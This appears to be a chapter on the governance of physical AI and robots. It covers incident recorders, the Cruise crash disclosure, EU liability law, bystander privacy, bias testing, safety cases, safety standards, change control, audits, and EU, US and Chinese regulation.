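These results support Ghassemi and colleagues' main point that an explanation isn't evidence that a particular answer is right, and that it can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Explanations may still be useful, but a hospital should test them like any other feature, by comparing doctors' decisions with and without them, especially in cases where the AI is wrong.

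### What a useful recorder stores

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an *ethical black box*, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal state, so that investigators could find out why the robot had caused an accident.

| What the recorder stores | What investigators can find out |
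|---|---|
| Sensor data | Whether the machine's sensors could detect the person |
| Internal state, such as detections, position estimates and planned paths | Where the software placed the person and what it intended to do |
| Versions of the software, model and map, and calibration settings | Which system to use in a replay |
| Commands and measured movements | Whether the brakes and motors did what the software requested |
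| Human actions, such as stop buttons and remote advice | Whether anyone intervened, and when |
| Times from synchronised clocks | Which event came first |

The investigation of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe relied on most of these. Outside video alone couldn't have shown how the software's classifications changed or where the operator was looking.

Synchronizing clocks needs particular care. The Cruise car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. If the brake and planner clocks had differed by a tenth of a second, investigators might have put these events in the wrong order.

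Current vehicle rules require much less. A typical American crash recorder stores data such as speed, accelerator position and brake use. A rule that NHTSA adopted in December 2024 extends the recorded period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the rate from two readings a second to ten. It doesn't require recorders to store camera images or the software's estimates of where people are.

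The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a separate log of events such as takeover requests, driver overrides, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. Each entry must identify the software version, but its time only has to be accurate to within one second. That is enough for the log's main purpose, which is to establish whether the driver or the software was in control. In a case like Cruise's, the log could show that the car began a manoeuvre after a collision, but not that the software had misjudged where the pedestrian was.

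### Cruise had the data

Cruise's own data was good enough for engineers to reconstruct its 2023 crash to hundredths of a second, but the company was not forthcoming with the authorities. According to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, before staff met officials the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian. In those meetings, staff played a video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging. They intended officials to learn of it from the video, but a poor internet connection probably kept some from seeing it properly. Journalists saw a version that ended before the dragging.

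California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video only on 13 October, 11 days after the crash. Cruise maintained it had shown the department the full video at the first meeting. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of federal crash reports, and another $500,000 after admitting it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

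Cruise chose what to emphasise and what to leave out, so a better recorder would have made no difference. Aviation largely avoids this problem by having independent investigators read the flight recorder. A road regulator could require companies to hand over the complete file by a deadline, along with the tools to read it.

The EU's Data Act gives users of connected products access to the data that their use generates. According to *Physical AI*, makers have had to design new products to allow this access since 12 September 2026. A hospital could therefore obtain data from its delivery robot without relying on the maker's summary. A visitor hit by the robot isn't its user, so they would normally have to get the data through the hospital, a regulator or a court.

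### When several firms supply the parts

Suppose one firm supplies the robot's detector, another the laser scanner, a third builds the robot, and the hospital fits a heavier cabinet. If the robot then hits a visitor, each can blame another. A visitor who has to prove negligence must find out which one was careless, and most of the evidence is on the firms' and the hospital's computers.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should make such claims easier. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. *Physical AI* notes that companies are liable under it even if they weren't at fault. The visitor can claim against the robot's manufacturer and the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the visitor can recover the full amount from either, and the firms then divide the cost. Sidley's *The EU AI Act's Machinery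 Exemption* warns makers of surgical robots that an AI component can lead to such a claim even if it complies with the AI Act and the medical device rules.

The visitor still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. But a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company does not comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the visitor shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules give companies a reason to keep good records.

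Liability can also move between firms after the sale. If the hospital's heavier cabinet counts as a substantial modification, the hospital may take on a manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that come from its own software updates. The directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which can include research models for robots. A company that builds such a model into a robot it sells is still liable for damage caused by defects in the model.

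Deciding what counts as a defect under the directive is difficult. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a detector that misses 2% of people might not be defective if a scanner stops the robot anyway. Defects are even harder to judge in products that keep learning after the sale. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to property and loss of data. A security robot that follows people because of their ethnicity, or films them in private, doesn't give rise to a claim under the directive unless it also causes such damage. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

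Suppliers also need to share information before anything goes wrong. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider will need. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. A sensible agreement would also cover log formats and clock synchronization, because investigators can't easily combine two firms' records if the times don't match.

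### People who never agreed to be recorded

A recording that helps an injured visitor also captures other people in the corridor. A robot can't ask each passer-by for consent, and someone who objects may have no other way to reach a ward. European data protection law doesn't always require consent, but it does require the organisation responsible for the recording to have a legal basis, inform the people recorded and collect no more data than necessary.

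Home robots can record even more intimate scenes. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up on social media. The maker, iRobot, had sent the images to a contractor whose workers labelled them for training AI, and some of those workers shared them online. iRobot said the robots' users were paid testers and employees who had agreed to the recording, but they presumably had not expected strangers to post the pictures.

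Street robots can also be used for surveillance. In 2023, 404 Media reported that the delivery company Serve Robotics had given Los Angeles police footage from one of its robots after people tried to steal the robot. That was a reasonable use of the footage, but the same cameras also film everyone else on the pavement.

### Three ways to keep less data

A developer can protect bystanders by keeping less data, but every method loses some evidence.

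| Method | What remains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| On-device processing | Detections and positions, without images | Evidence of people the detector missed |
| Short retention | All data, but only for hours or days | Evidence of injuries that people report later |
| Event-triggered recording | Images from shortly before and after a trigger, such as an impact | Errors that didn't set off the trigger, and ordinary encounters for comparison |

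With *on-device processing*, the robot analyses images itself and then deletes them. This protects privacy well, but the remaining data contains the detector's mistakes. If the detector misses a wheelchair user, the record shows an empty corridor, and nobody can tell that it is wrong.

Short data retention gives investigators everything they need only if they act quickly. A patient may not realise until a week after a fall that it broke a bone, and a pattern of near misses may take months to emerge. The hospital can reduce this problem by letting anyone involved in an incident ask it to keep the relevant data.

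Event-triggered recording saves the most storage. The robot keeps overwriting a short buffer and saves it only when triggered. Four cameras that each produce 4 megabits per second generate about 7.2 gigabytes an hour, while a 30-second clip takes only 60 megabytes. This method suits crash investigation but works badly for fairness tests. In the earlier hospital example, the robots fail to detect wheelchair users 750 times a year but hit them only 3 times. A recorder triggered only by impacts would capture 3 of those 750 failures. Hard braking is no better as a trigger, because a robot doesn't brake for someone it hasn't detected.

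It would help if the robots also saved recordings from a small random sample of their driving time, chosen regardless of what the detector reports. A sample of about 6% would include about 300 of the year's 5,000 encounters with wheelchair users, enough to test for a 1% miss rate. But it would also include about 6,600 encounters with people of all kinds, most of them uneventful.

A hospital could reasonably combine these methods. Its robots could process most images on the device, save short clips after impacts and stops, and keep a random sample under tighter access rules until staff have labelled it.

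### Using sensitive data to find bias

Labelling that sample creates another legal problem. European law gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, such as health and ethnic origin. According to 2019 guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, footage of someone in a wheelchair doesn't automatically fall into these categories. But labelling the footage to record who uses a wheelchair probably turns it into health data. The developer therefore needs permission to process the information that would reveal the detector's higher miss rate.

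The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data to find and correct bias. The amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, extend this permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI. The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. According to National Law Review, the data protection authorities asked in January for the processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text requires strict necessity.

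The developer must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be good enough. It also has to restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A delivery robot's maker may not be able to rely on these provisions, because the amendments leave AI in machinery mainly to separate machinery rules.

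Some of these conditions make testing harder. Once a developer has corrected the bias and deleted the images, it can't check the next version of the detector on the same people, even though an update could bring the bias back. The ban on sharing also prevents a robot maker from sending the labelled images to the firm that supplied the detector. The supplier could instead send each new version to the robot maker, which would run it on the images and return only the number of misses in each group.

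## Safety cases, standards and certification

A hospital deciding whether to let a robot into its corridors needs more than any single test result. Someone has to combine results such as the number of people a new detector misses in each group, the stopping distance and a clean test record into one judgement about a particular machine in a particular building. Safety engineers set out the argument for that judgement in a safety case. *Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or company meets a stated standard. A robot's scanner can be certified even if nobody has shown that the robot is safe on the children's ward.

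### A safety case for the delivery robot

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends naming the software versions, the tasks, the operating domain, who has authority over the machine, and how much risk is acceptable. The delivery robot's top claim might be:

> With software version 4.2, the robot delivers medicines and samples within its operating domain, under the authority of ward staff, and causes less than one serious injury per million operating hours.

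If the hospital runs four robots, each for 5,000 hours a year, this limit allows one serious injury in 50 years. The operating domain covers five named floors that are level and at most slightly damp, a cabinet weighing up to 60 kilograms, and a speed of half a metre per second near people.

The engineers then divide the top claim into smaller claims, one for each hazard. A real case would cover many more hazards than these three, and all the figures here are invented.

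| Hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hits someone | Two laser scanners, one at footrest height, stop it in time | 30,000 staged approaches, by people on foot and in wheelchairs, without a missed stop; brake measurements |
| A patient gets the wrong medicine | Only the right ward can open a drawer, and a nurse scans each medicine | 10,000 trial deliveries without a wrong opening; hospital data on scanning errors |
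| The robot blocks an emergency team | Staff can push it aside within 10 seconds | 30 successful drills |

For collisions, suppose the robot meets ten people an hour and its policy steers it dangerously close to one in 1,000 of them. That makes 10,000 dangerous approaches per million hours. By the rule of three, the staged approaches support a claim that the scanners fail to stop the robot in at most one in 10,000 such approaches, which leaves one collision per million hours. If one collision in ten causes a serious injury, the estimate is 0.1 serious injuries per million hours.

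The drills are the weakest evidence in the table, because 30 successes rule out only failure rates above about 10%. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against merging different kinds of evidence into one score. A mathematical proof applies to the real machine only if its model of that machine is accurate, and an injury-free year may mean only that staff were careful around the robot.

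The figure of one dangerous approach in 1,000 depends partly on the person detector, a learned component that needs its own argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for building one, covering the component's role in the whole system, requirements, data, training, testing and use in the finished machine.

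*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies this method to a learned pedestrian detector for emergency braking, and reports that the full process produced 34 pieces of safety evidence. The system ran only in a simulator and had a deliberately small operating domain. The paper shows that a team can write a complete safety case for a learned component, but that doing so takes a lot of work even for one component.

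### An assumption that can break the argument

The collision argument assumes that the robot slows by at least 1 metre per second every second when it brakes. If it is travelling at half a metre per second, it needs 1.56 metres of clearance from someone walking towards it, so the engineers set the scanners to trigger at 1.8 metres.

Now suppose the floor is wet from mopping, so the robot slows only half as quickly and needs 2.48 metres. The scanners detect the person at 1.8 metres, as they did in the tests, but the robot is still moving when she reaches it.

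If the floors are that wet for 2% of operating hours, 200 of the 10,000 dangerous approaches happen on a wet floor. If half of those end in a collision and one collision in ten causes a serious injury, the robot causes 10 serious injuries per million hours, ten times the limit in the top claim. The scanner tests are still correct, but they no longer support the conclusion.

The engineers should therefore write this assumption into the safety case and make someone responsible for it. A brake test each morning would detect worn brakes but not a floor mopped at noon, so the hospital would also have to keep the robot out of a mopped corridor until the floor dries.

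### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to collect reasons why it is. In traditional hazard analysis, they start from how the system could hurt someone, so they look for problems instead.

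The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because Nimrods had flown for 30 years. They had also left about 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved.

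Defenders reply that a safety case at least opens its reasoning to criticism. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) includes templates for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false. A defeater for the robot's scanner claim might be that every person in the staged approaches wore dark trousers, while patients often wear pale gowns. The engineers then have to rule it out, run more tests or weaken the claim.

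Defeaters only help if somebody looks for them seriously. An engineer under pressure to meet a launch date can list five weak objections and dismiss them all. It is better to have an independent reviewer with the power to delay the launch write the defeaters. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases shortened, not abandoned, and suggested calling them "risk cases".

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents, because companies rarely build the same machine with and without one. The Nimrod's safety case shows that a bad case can hide known problems, but it doesn't show that the engineers would have found them without one. A safety case is most useful alongside a hazard analysis by people who don't have to defend the result.

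### What the main standards contribute

Engineers don't have to invent every part of the argument, because standards set out accepted methods for many of them.

| Standard | What it contributes | Where learned components strain it |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Functional safety for electronic control systems in general | Nobody writes a learned function line by line from a specification |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Functional safety for road vehicles | The software can cause harm without any fault |
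| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault | Nobody can list every situation a model will handle badly |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Data, training and testing of AI in road vehicles | It can't say how much data is enough for every use |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | What a safety case for an autonomous product should cover | It sets no pass mark, so much depends on the assessor |
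| ISO 14971 (2019) | Risk management for medical devices | Risk can change with the hospital, its patients and how doctors use the advice |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Safety of industrial robots and their workplaces | It was written mainly for industrial sites, so it doesn't cover a hospital corridor |

IEC 61508 grades protective functions by *safety integrity level*, from 1 to 4. For a function in constant use, level 2 allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If the delivery robot relied on its person detector alone, met ten people an hour and missed 2% of them, it would miss 0.2 people an hour, which is 200,000 times the limit. A laser scanner can realistically reach level 2, so engineers usually use the scanner to stop the robot and the detector to plan a smooth path.

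ISO 26262 applies the same approach to cars. It rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm. A driverless car has no driver to step in, so that last factor can do much less to lower the rating.

The Cruise crash shows why functional safety, which addresses malfunctions, isn't enough. Engineers found no malfunction that could have contributed to the crash. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without one, from the limits of a sensor or model, a gap in the specification or foreseeable misuse. It classifies situations as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous, and developers try to find the unknown hazardous ones and make them safe. Cruise apparently hadn't identified a pedestrian lying close to the front bumper as a hazardous situation.

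ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on the AI itself, such as how to specify and check a training dataset. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case for an autonomous product must address. It also calls for companies to track indicators that would show whether an assumption fails in use, such as how often a robot takes longer than expected to stop.

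ISO 14971 requires makers of medical devices to estimate risks, reduce them, weigh what remains against the benefits, and keep collecting information after the sale. This approach suits medical AI quite well, because a program that misses some cancers can still help patients overall. The risk is hard to estimate, though, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on whether a doctor believes it.

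Meeting a standard is only one argument for safety. For example, a robot can meet ISO 10218's requirements on speed and stopping and still bring a patient the wrong medicine. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists conformance to standards among the usual arguments for conventional systems, along with past use, field tests, simulation and formal proofs. It also cites a discussion of the pitfalls of using these arguments for autonomous systems.

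### Standards for humanoids

Existing robot standards fit humanoids badly because many protective stops rely on a machine staying where it is when it loses power. By 2025, an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, which will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Outside factories, ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for personal care robots (*EmbodiedGovBench*, 2026). Its first edition dates from 2014, well before developers began putting vision-language-action models in humanoids.

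China is moving faster: its market regulator approved six national standards for humanoid robots in 2026, including one on how they perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The perception standard has the prefix GB/T, which is used for voluntary national standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft government plan calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and for more than 200 companies to apply them.

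### Six proposed levels of trustworthiness

None of these standards gives a robot one overall grade. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels for grading the strength of justified claims about a deployed system.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0, none | Nothing beyond a demonstration or prototype |
| T1, constrained | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within physical limits, under constant supervision |
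| T2, partial | Selected skills, with monitoring and a person ready to take over |
| T3, conditional | A complete task under validated conditions, including noticing when those conditions no longer hold |
| T4, high | Several tasks, and handling a defined set of failures without immediate human help |
| T5, sustained | Continued trust as tasks, software and conditions change, because a controlled process keeps checking the evidence |

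An assessor looks at the robot's capability, safety, protective systems, evidence and management in use. The robot's overall level can't be higher than the level of its weakest safety-critical area. If the delivery robot reached T4 in every area except evidence, where it reached T2, its overall level would be T2.

A level also applies to only one use of a robot. The delivery robot might be at T3 on its usual five floors and at T0 in a new building. It can lose a level after an unresolved incident or when the evidence for that level goes out of date.

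The survey says the levels aren't a certification scheme. They contain no numerical thresholds, and a standards body would have to set those for each field. Until then, two assessors could reasonably assign the same robot different levels.

The levels also combine the strength of the evidence with how much the robot does alone. T4 refers to several tasks or combinations of skills, yet according to the survey, a narrow industrial system could support a T4 claim. A buyer could wrongly conclude that a T3 robot is safer than a T1 robot, although a T1 robot behind a fence may be less likely to hurt anyone. The levels are more useful as a checklist for questioning a supplier than as a score for a robot.

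### Why an update can void old evidence

The difference between T4 and T5 is mostly about change. Suppose a developer tests an old and a new detector on the same 3,000 recorded encounters. The old one misses 60 people and the new one misses 45, but the old detector found 20 of those 45, and most of those 20 might be patients on crutches. In that case, the new detector misses fewer people overall but increases the risk to patients on crutches.

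If robots have run for 40,000 hours without an injury and their detector is then replaced, that record doesn't automatically apply to the new one. With the new detector, the robots may take different paths and encounter different situations.

Redoing every test after every update would be wasteful, and might discourage a company from fixing a known problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends analysing which claims a change affects and repeating only the tests that support them. The delivery robot's safety case makes this easier:

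| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that probably still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New person detector | Miss rates by group; how often the robot gets dangerously close | Scanner tests, brake measurements, drawer tests |
| Heavier cabinet | Braking distance, tipping, pushing the robot aside | Detector and drawer tests |
| New drawer lock | Drawer tests | Everything about collisions |
| New ward | Route inspection, drills, detector tests with that ward's patients | Drawer tests and most measurements of the machine itself |

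The table works only if the parts are separate. For example, a new detector that uses more computing power could delay the software that controls the drawers, so engineers also need a short test of the whole robot. *EmbodiedGovBench* proposes a benchmark for part of this problem. It would measure whether a deployed system stays within its limits and remains recoverable, auditable and open to human override when conditions change, and whether upgrades are safe.

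Regulators have started to require change control. UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to have a system for managing vehicle software updates. It entered into force in January 2021, according to the reference list of *Governable Individuals* (2026). 刘 reports that China's ethics guidelines for robot research call for a new risk assessment after a major technical update, an added function, an increase in autonomy or a change of use.

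### Planning changes in advance

A company normally needs new permission from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical AI device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the company to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make the changes described in it without a new application.

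A plan has three parts, according to guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024. The first describes the changes the company intends to make. The second sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another.

Suppose a program flags bleeding on brain scans. The plan might allow the company to retrain it for new scanner models. The company would have to test the new version on 500 scans with bleeding, and the lower end of the 95% interval for its sensitivity would have to be at least 88%. A version that detects the bleeding in 460 of the 500 scans would pass, since its interval runs from about 89% to 94%. The plan wouldn't cover changing the program to detect tumours as well, because that is a new purpose.

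A fixed test can also become less reliable when a company uses it repeatedly. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new scans each time.

A robot maker could use the same approach. Its plan might allow a new detector as long as the scanners and top speed stay the same, the miss rate doesn't rise for any group, and the robot passes a set of staged encounters. Robots like the delivery robot have no equivalent of the FDA's authorisation, so the hospital would have to put the plan in its purchase contract.

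### An audit of robots that clean hospital ventilation

An *audit* is a systematic check of a system, and of the organisation behind it, against stated requirements. In *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) developed an audit framework for robots and applied it to a real case, robots that clean hospital ventilation systems in the European Union. The robots learned to control their movements through *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error.

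The framework turns legal duties, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring after the sale, into criteria that an auditor can check at each stage from development to use. For human oversight, an auditor might check that a technician can stop a robot inside a duct and retrieve it.

The researchers identify three features of such robots that make them hard to audit:

- *The gap between simulation and reality.* In a real duct, for example, dust or a dented panel may change how the robot moves.
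- *An opaque policy.* An auditor can't read a learned policy to find out what the robot will do in a new situation.
- *Divided responsibility.* Several organisations are involved, so an auditor has to establish which of them is responsible for each duty.

The law was complicated too, because the AI Act, the EU's Machinery Regulation and sector-specific rules all applied to the robots. The *harmonised standards* that would set out how companies can comply with the AI Act weren't available yet. Lucaj and colleagues offer their framework partly as a practical aid for organisations facing this uncertainty with few resources.

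Lucaj and colleagues report that auditing helps with compliance and improves the system when it starts early in development. They also find that existing audit methods, designed mainly for software and for models trained on labelled examples, aren't sufficient for robots, because evidence of compliance from a simulator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. They therefore argue for audits that fit each system and setting instead of one checklist for all.

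If a robot cleans 10,000 simulated ducts and 20 real ones without damaging any, the simulated runs support a damage rate of at most 0.03%, but only for simulated ducts. For real ducts, the 20 successes rule out only rates above about 14%, which is more than 400 times as high. An auditor who accepted the first figure for a real hospital could badly underestimate the risk. This concern is consistent with Jin and colleagues' tests, in which real robot arms did much worse than simulated ones.

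*Pragmatic auditing* (2024) also supports the finding about starting early. It describes an audit of the vision module of GARMI, a robot that researchers are developing to care for older people. The team had analysed the ethics of the design in depth, but had kept too few records of its data and models for anyone to audit the whole system. An audit at that stage could still improve the robot and reduce the later cost of compliance.

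Each study covers one robot, and the ventilation study tested a framework that its own authors had designed. It shows that the framework can be applied to a real deployment and identifies where software methods fall short, but it doesn't show that audited robots injure fewer people.

### Europe moves AI in machinery into machinery law

The overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation was about to change. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The part on machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. (KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work.)

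An annex to the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, the act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few of the act's provisions apply, and lawmakers put AI requirements into the product law instead. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so a surgical robot with high-risk AI must meet both medical device law and the AI Act.

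The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Under the adopted text (Council of the EU version, 2026), these requirements should give protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules in areas such as risk management, data, human oversight, logs and the reporting of serious incidents. The AI Act's own high-risk rules apply from the same date for medical devices and other regulated products, and from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

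Companies can keep selling a type of high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply, as long as its design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, the system must comply fully. This is sensible change control because evidence for the old design may not apply to the new one, but it could also give companies a reason to delay useful updates.

*ARC* (2026) points out that working near people or in healthcare doesn't by itself make a robot's AI high-risk. Under the amended act, an AI function that only assists users or improves performance isn't automatically high-risk if its failure wouldn't endanger anyone. The delivery robot's maker might argue that the scanners prevent collisions and the detector only plans smooth paths. That argument would fail if the scanners couldn't stop the robot in time on some floors.

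### Double assessment or a gap in protection

Industry groups had argued that manufacturers would face two assessments of the same machine. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized company. The trade association also complains that medical device makers still have overlapping duties, and says 95% of them are small or innovative growing companies.

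The €600,000 is a maximum, and DIGITALEUROPE based it on a 2025 report by a German AI industry association and an institute linked to an investment firm. The complaint about double assessment is also overstated. The AI Act already let makers of Section A products show compliance with it as part of the assessment their product law requires, and combine much of the risk management and paperwork. They would still have had to meet two sets of requirements, which takes time and expert advice even with a single assessment.

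Trade unions fear that the change will leave workers with less protection. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), both from the European Trade Union Confederation, describe a hypothetical forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. When a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the AI doesn't recognise him and the driver has to brake herself. There is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Ståhl and Romani say that nobody yet knows how completely the AI Act's safeguards will reappear in machinery law, and that technical standards can't fill the gap because they only explain how to meet duties already in the law.

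Their worry about what the Commission will write is reasonable. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* agrees that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, and that the result will depend on the new requirements. But the move only partly explains the wait until August 2028. The high-risk rules for products hadn't started to apply, and the same amendments postponed them by a year, to August 2028, even for products that stayed in Section A. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its AI requirements no later than medical devices.

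In the meantime, machinery law also addresses AI. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* finds a few provisions in the Machinery Regulation on autonomous and self-learning machines. The regulation is due to apply from January 2027 and requires an independent assessment of some safety functions that use machine learning. But it refers to "self-evolving behaviour", so companies may dispute whether it covers a model that stops learning before the machine is sold. A forklift maker must still make a safe machine, but until 2028 it may not have to document its training data in the way the AI Act would have required.

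Others think the amendments changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes more cosmetic than real, because they mainly provide more time. Two sets of rules also don't necessarily protect people better than one. *AI Robotics in Healthcare* argues that neither medical device law nor the AI Act deals adequately with many risks to patients from AI in treatment and nursing.

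The dispute is over whether the Commission can write AI requirements for machines that are as strict as the AI Act's but easier to apply. For example, a machinery rule could require braking tests on wet floors, which a general AI law is unlikely to mention. Manufacturers will gain little if the Commission only copies the AI Act's wording, but leaving parts out would prove the unions right.

### The United States and China

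The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, so the route to market depends heavily on the product. The FDA reviews many medical devices before sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, most of which regulators wrote for cars with human drivers. According to the law firm Freshfields, NHTSA is proposing to amend those standards for automated vehicles without manual controls and has exempted one robotaxi maker from some of them.

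| Product | Who checks it before sale | Where the AI requirements are |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery in the EU | Usually the manufacturer, but an independent body for some self-learning safety functions | Machinery Regulation, by August 2028 |
| Medical devices in the EU | An independent body, except for most of the lowest-risk devices | Medical device law, plus the AI Act from August 2028 |
| Medical devices in the US | The FDA, for many devices | FDA guidance, including change control plans |
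| Road vehicles in the US | The manufacturer | Few specific requirements; vehicle standards are being adapted |
| Humanoids in China | Not settled yet | Voluntary standards now, mandatory ones planned |

China published a report on the ethics of embodied AI on 13 October 2026, according to *China veröffentlicht Bericht über ethische Governance für verkörperte KI* (2026). The Chinese report defines five risk levels, R1 to R5, by how severe the possible consequences are. The risks it covers include injury, invasion of privacy, discrimination, loss of human autonomy, confusion about what a machine is or can do, and unclear responsibility after an incident. It also calls for safeguards and named responsibilities at every stage, from design to disposal.

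Grading by severity is a reasonable way to decide how much evidence a robot needs, but it can't measure whether a safeguard works. If a second scanner makes the delivery robot ten times less likely to hit a frail patient, a safety engineer would record a large reduction in risk, but the robot would presumably stay at the same level because the worst possible outcome is still a broken hip.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is now planning nine mandatory national standards, including standards for the electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design of humanoid robots. *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a ministry notice, invites comments on the plans from 3 to 9 December.

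Xinhua reports that the ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep showing that it is a robot, ask before intimate physical contact and have a single control that turns off its emotional mode. The maker would have to encrypt biometric data, and all stored data would have to be irreversibly destroyed when the robot is scrapped. Each robot would also carry a unique, unalterable code, which could help investigators trace it after an accident.

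These requirements are unusually specific, and an inspector could check most of them on a finished robot. The standard would also forbid robots from encouraging emotional dependence, which is much harder to check. Protection against injury will depend more on the electrical and mechanical standards. All nine standards are proposed but not yet written, so they don't yet specify how hard a humanoid may push a person or how it must behave when it starts to fall.
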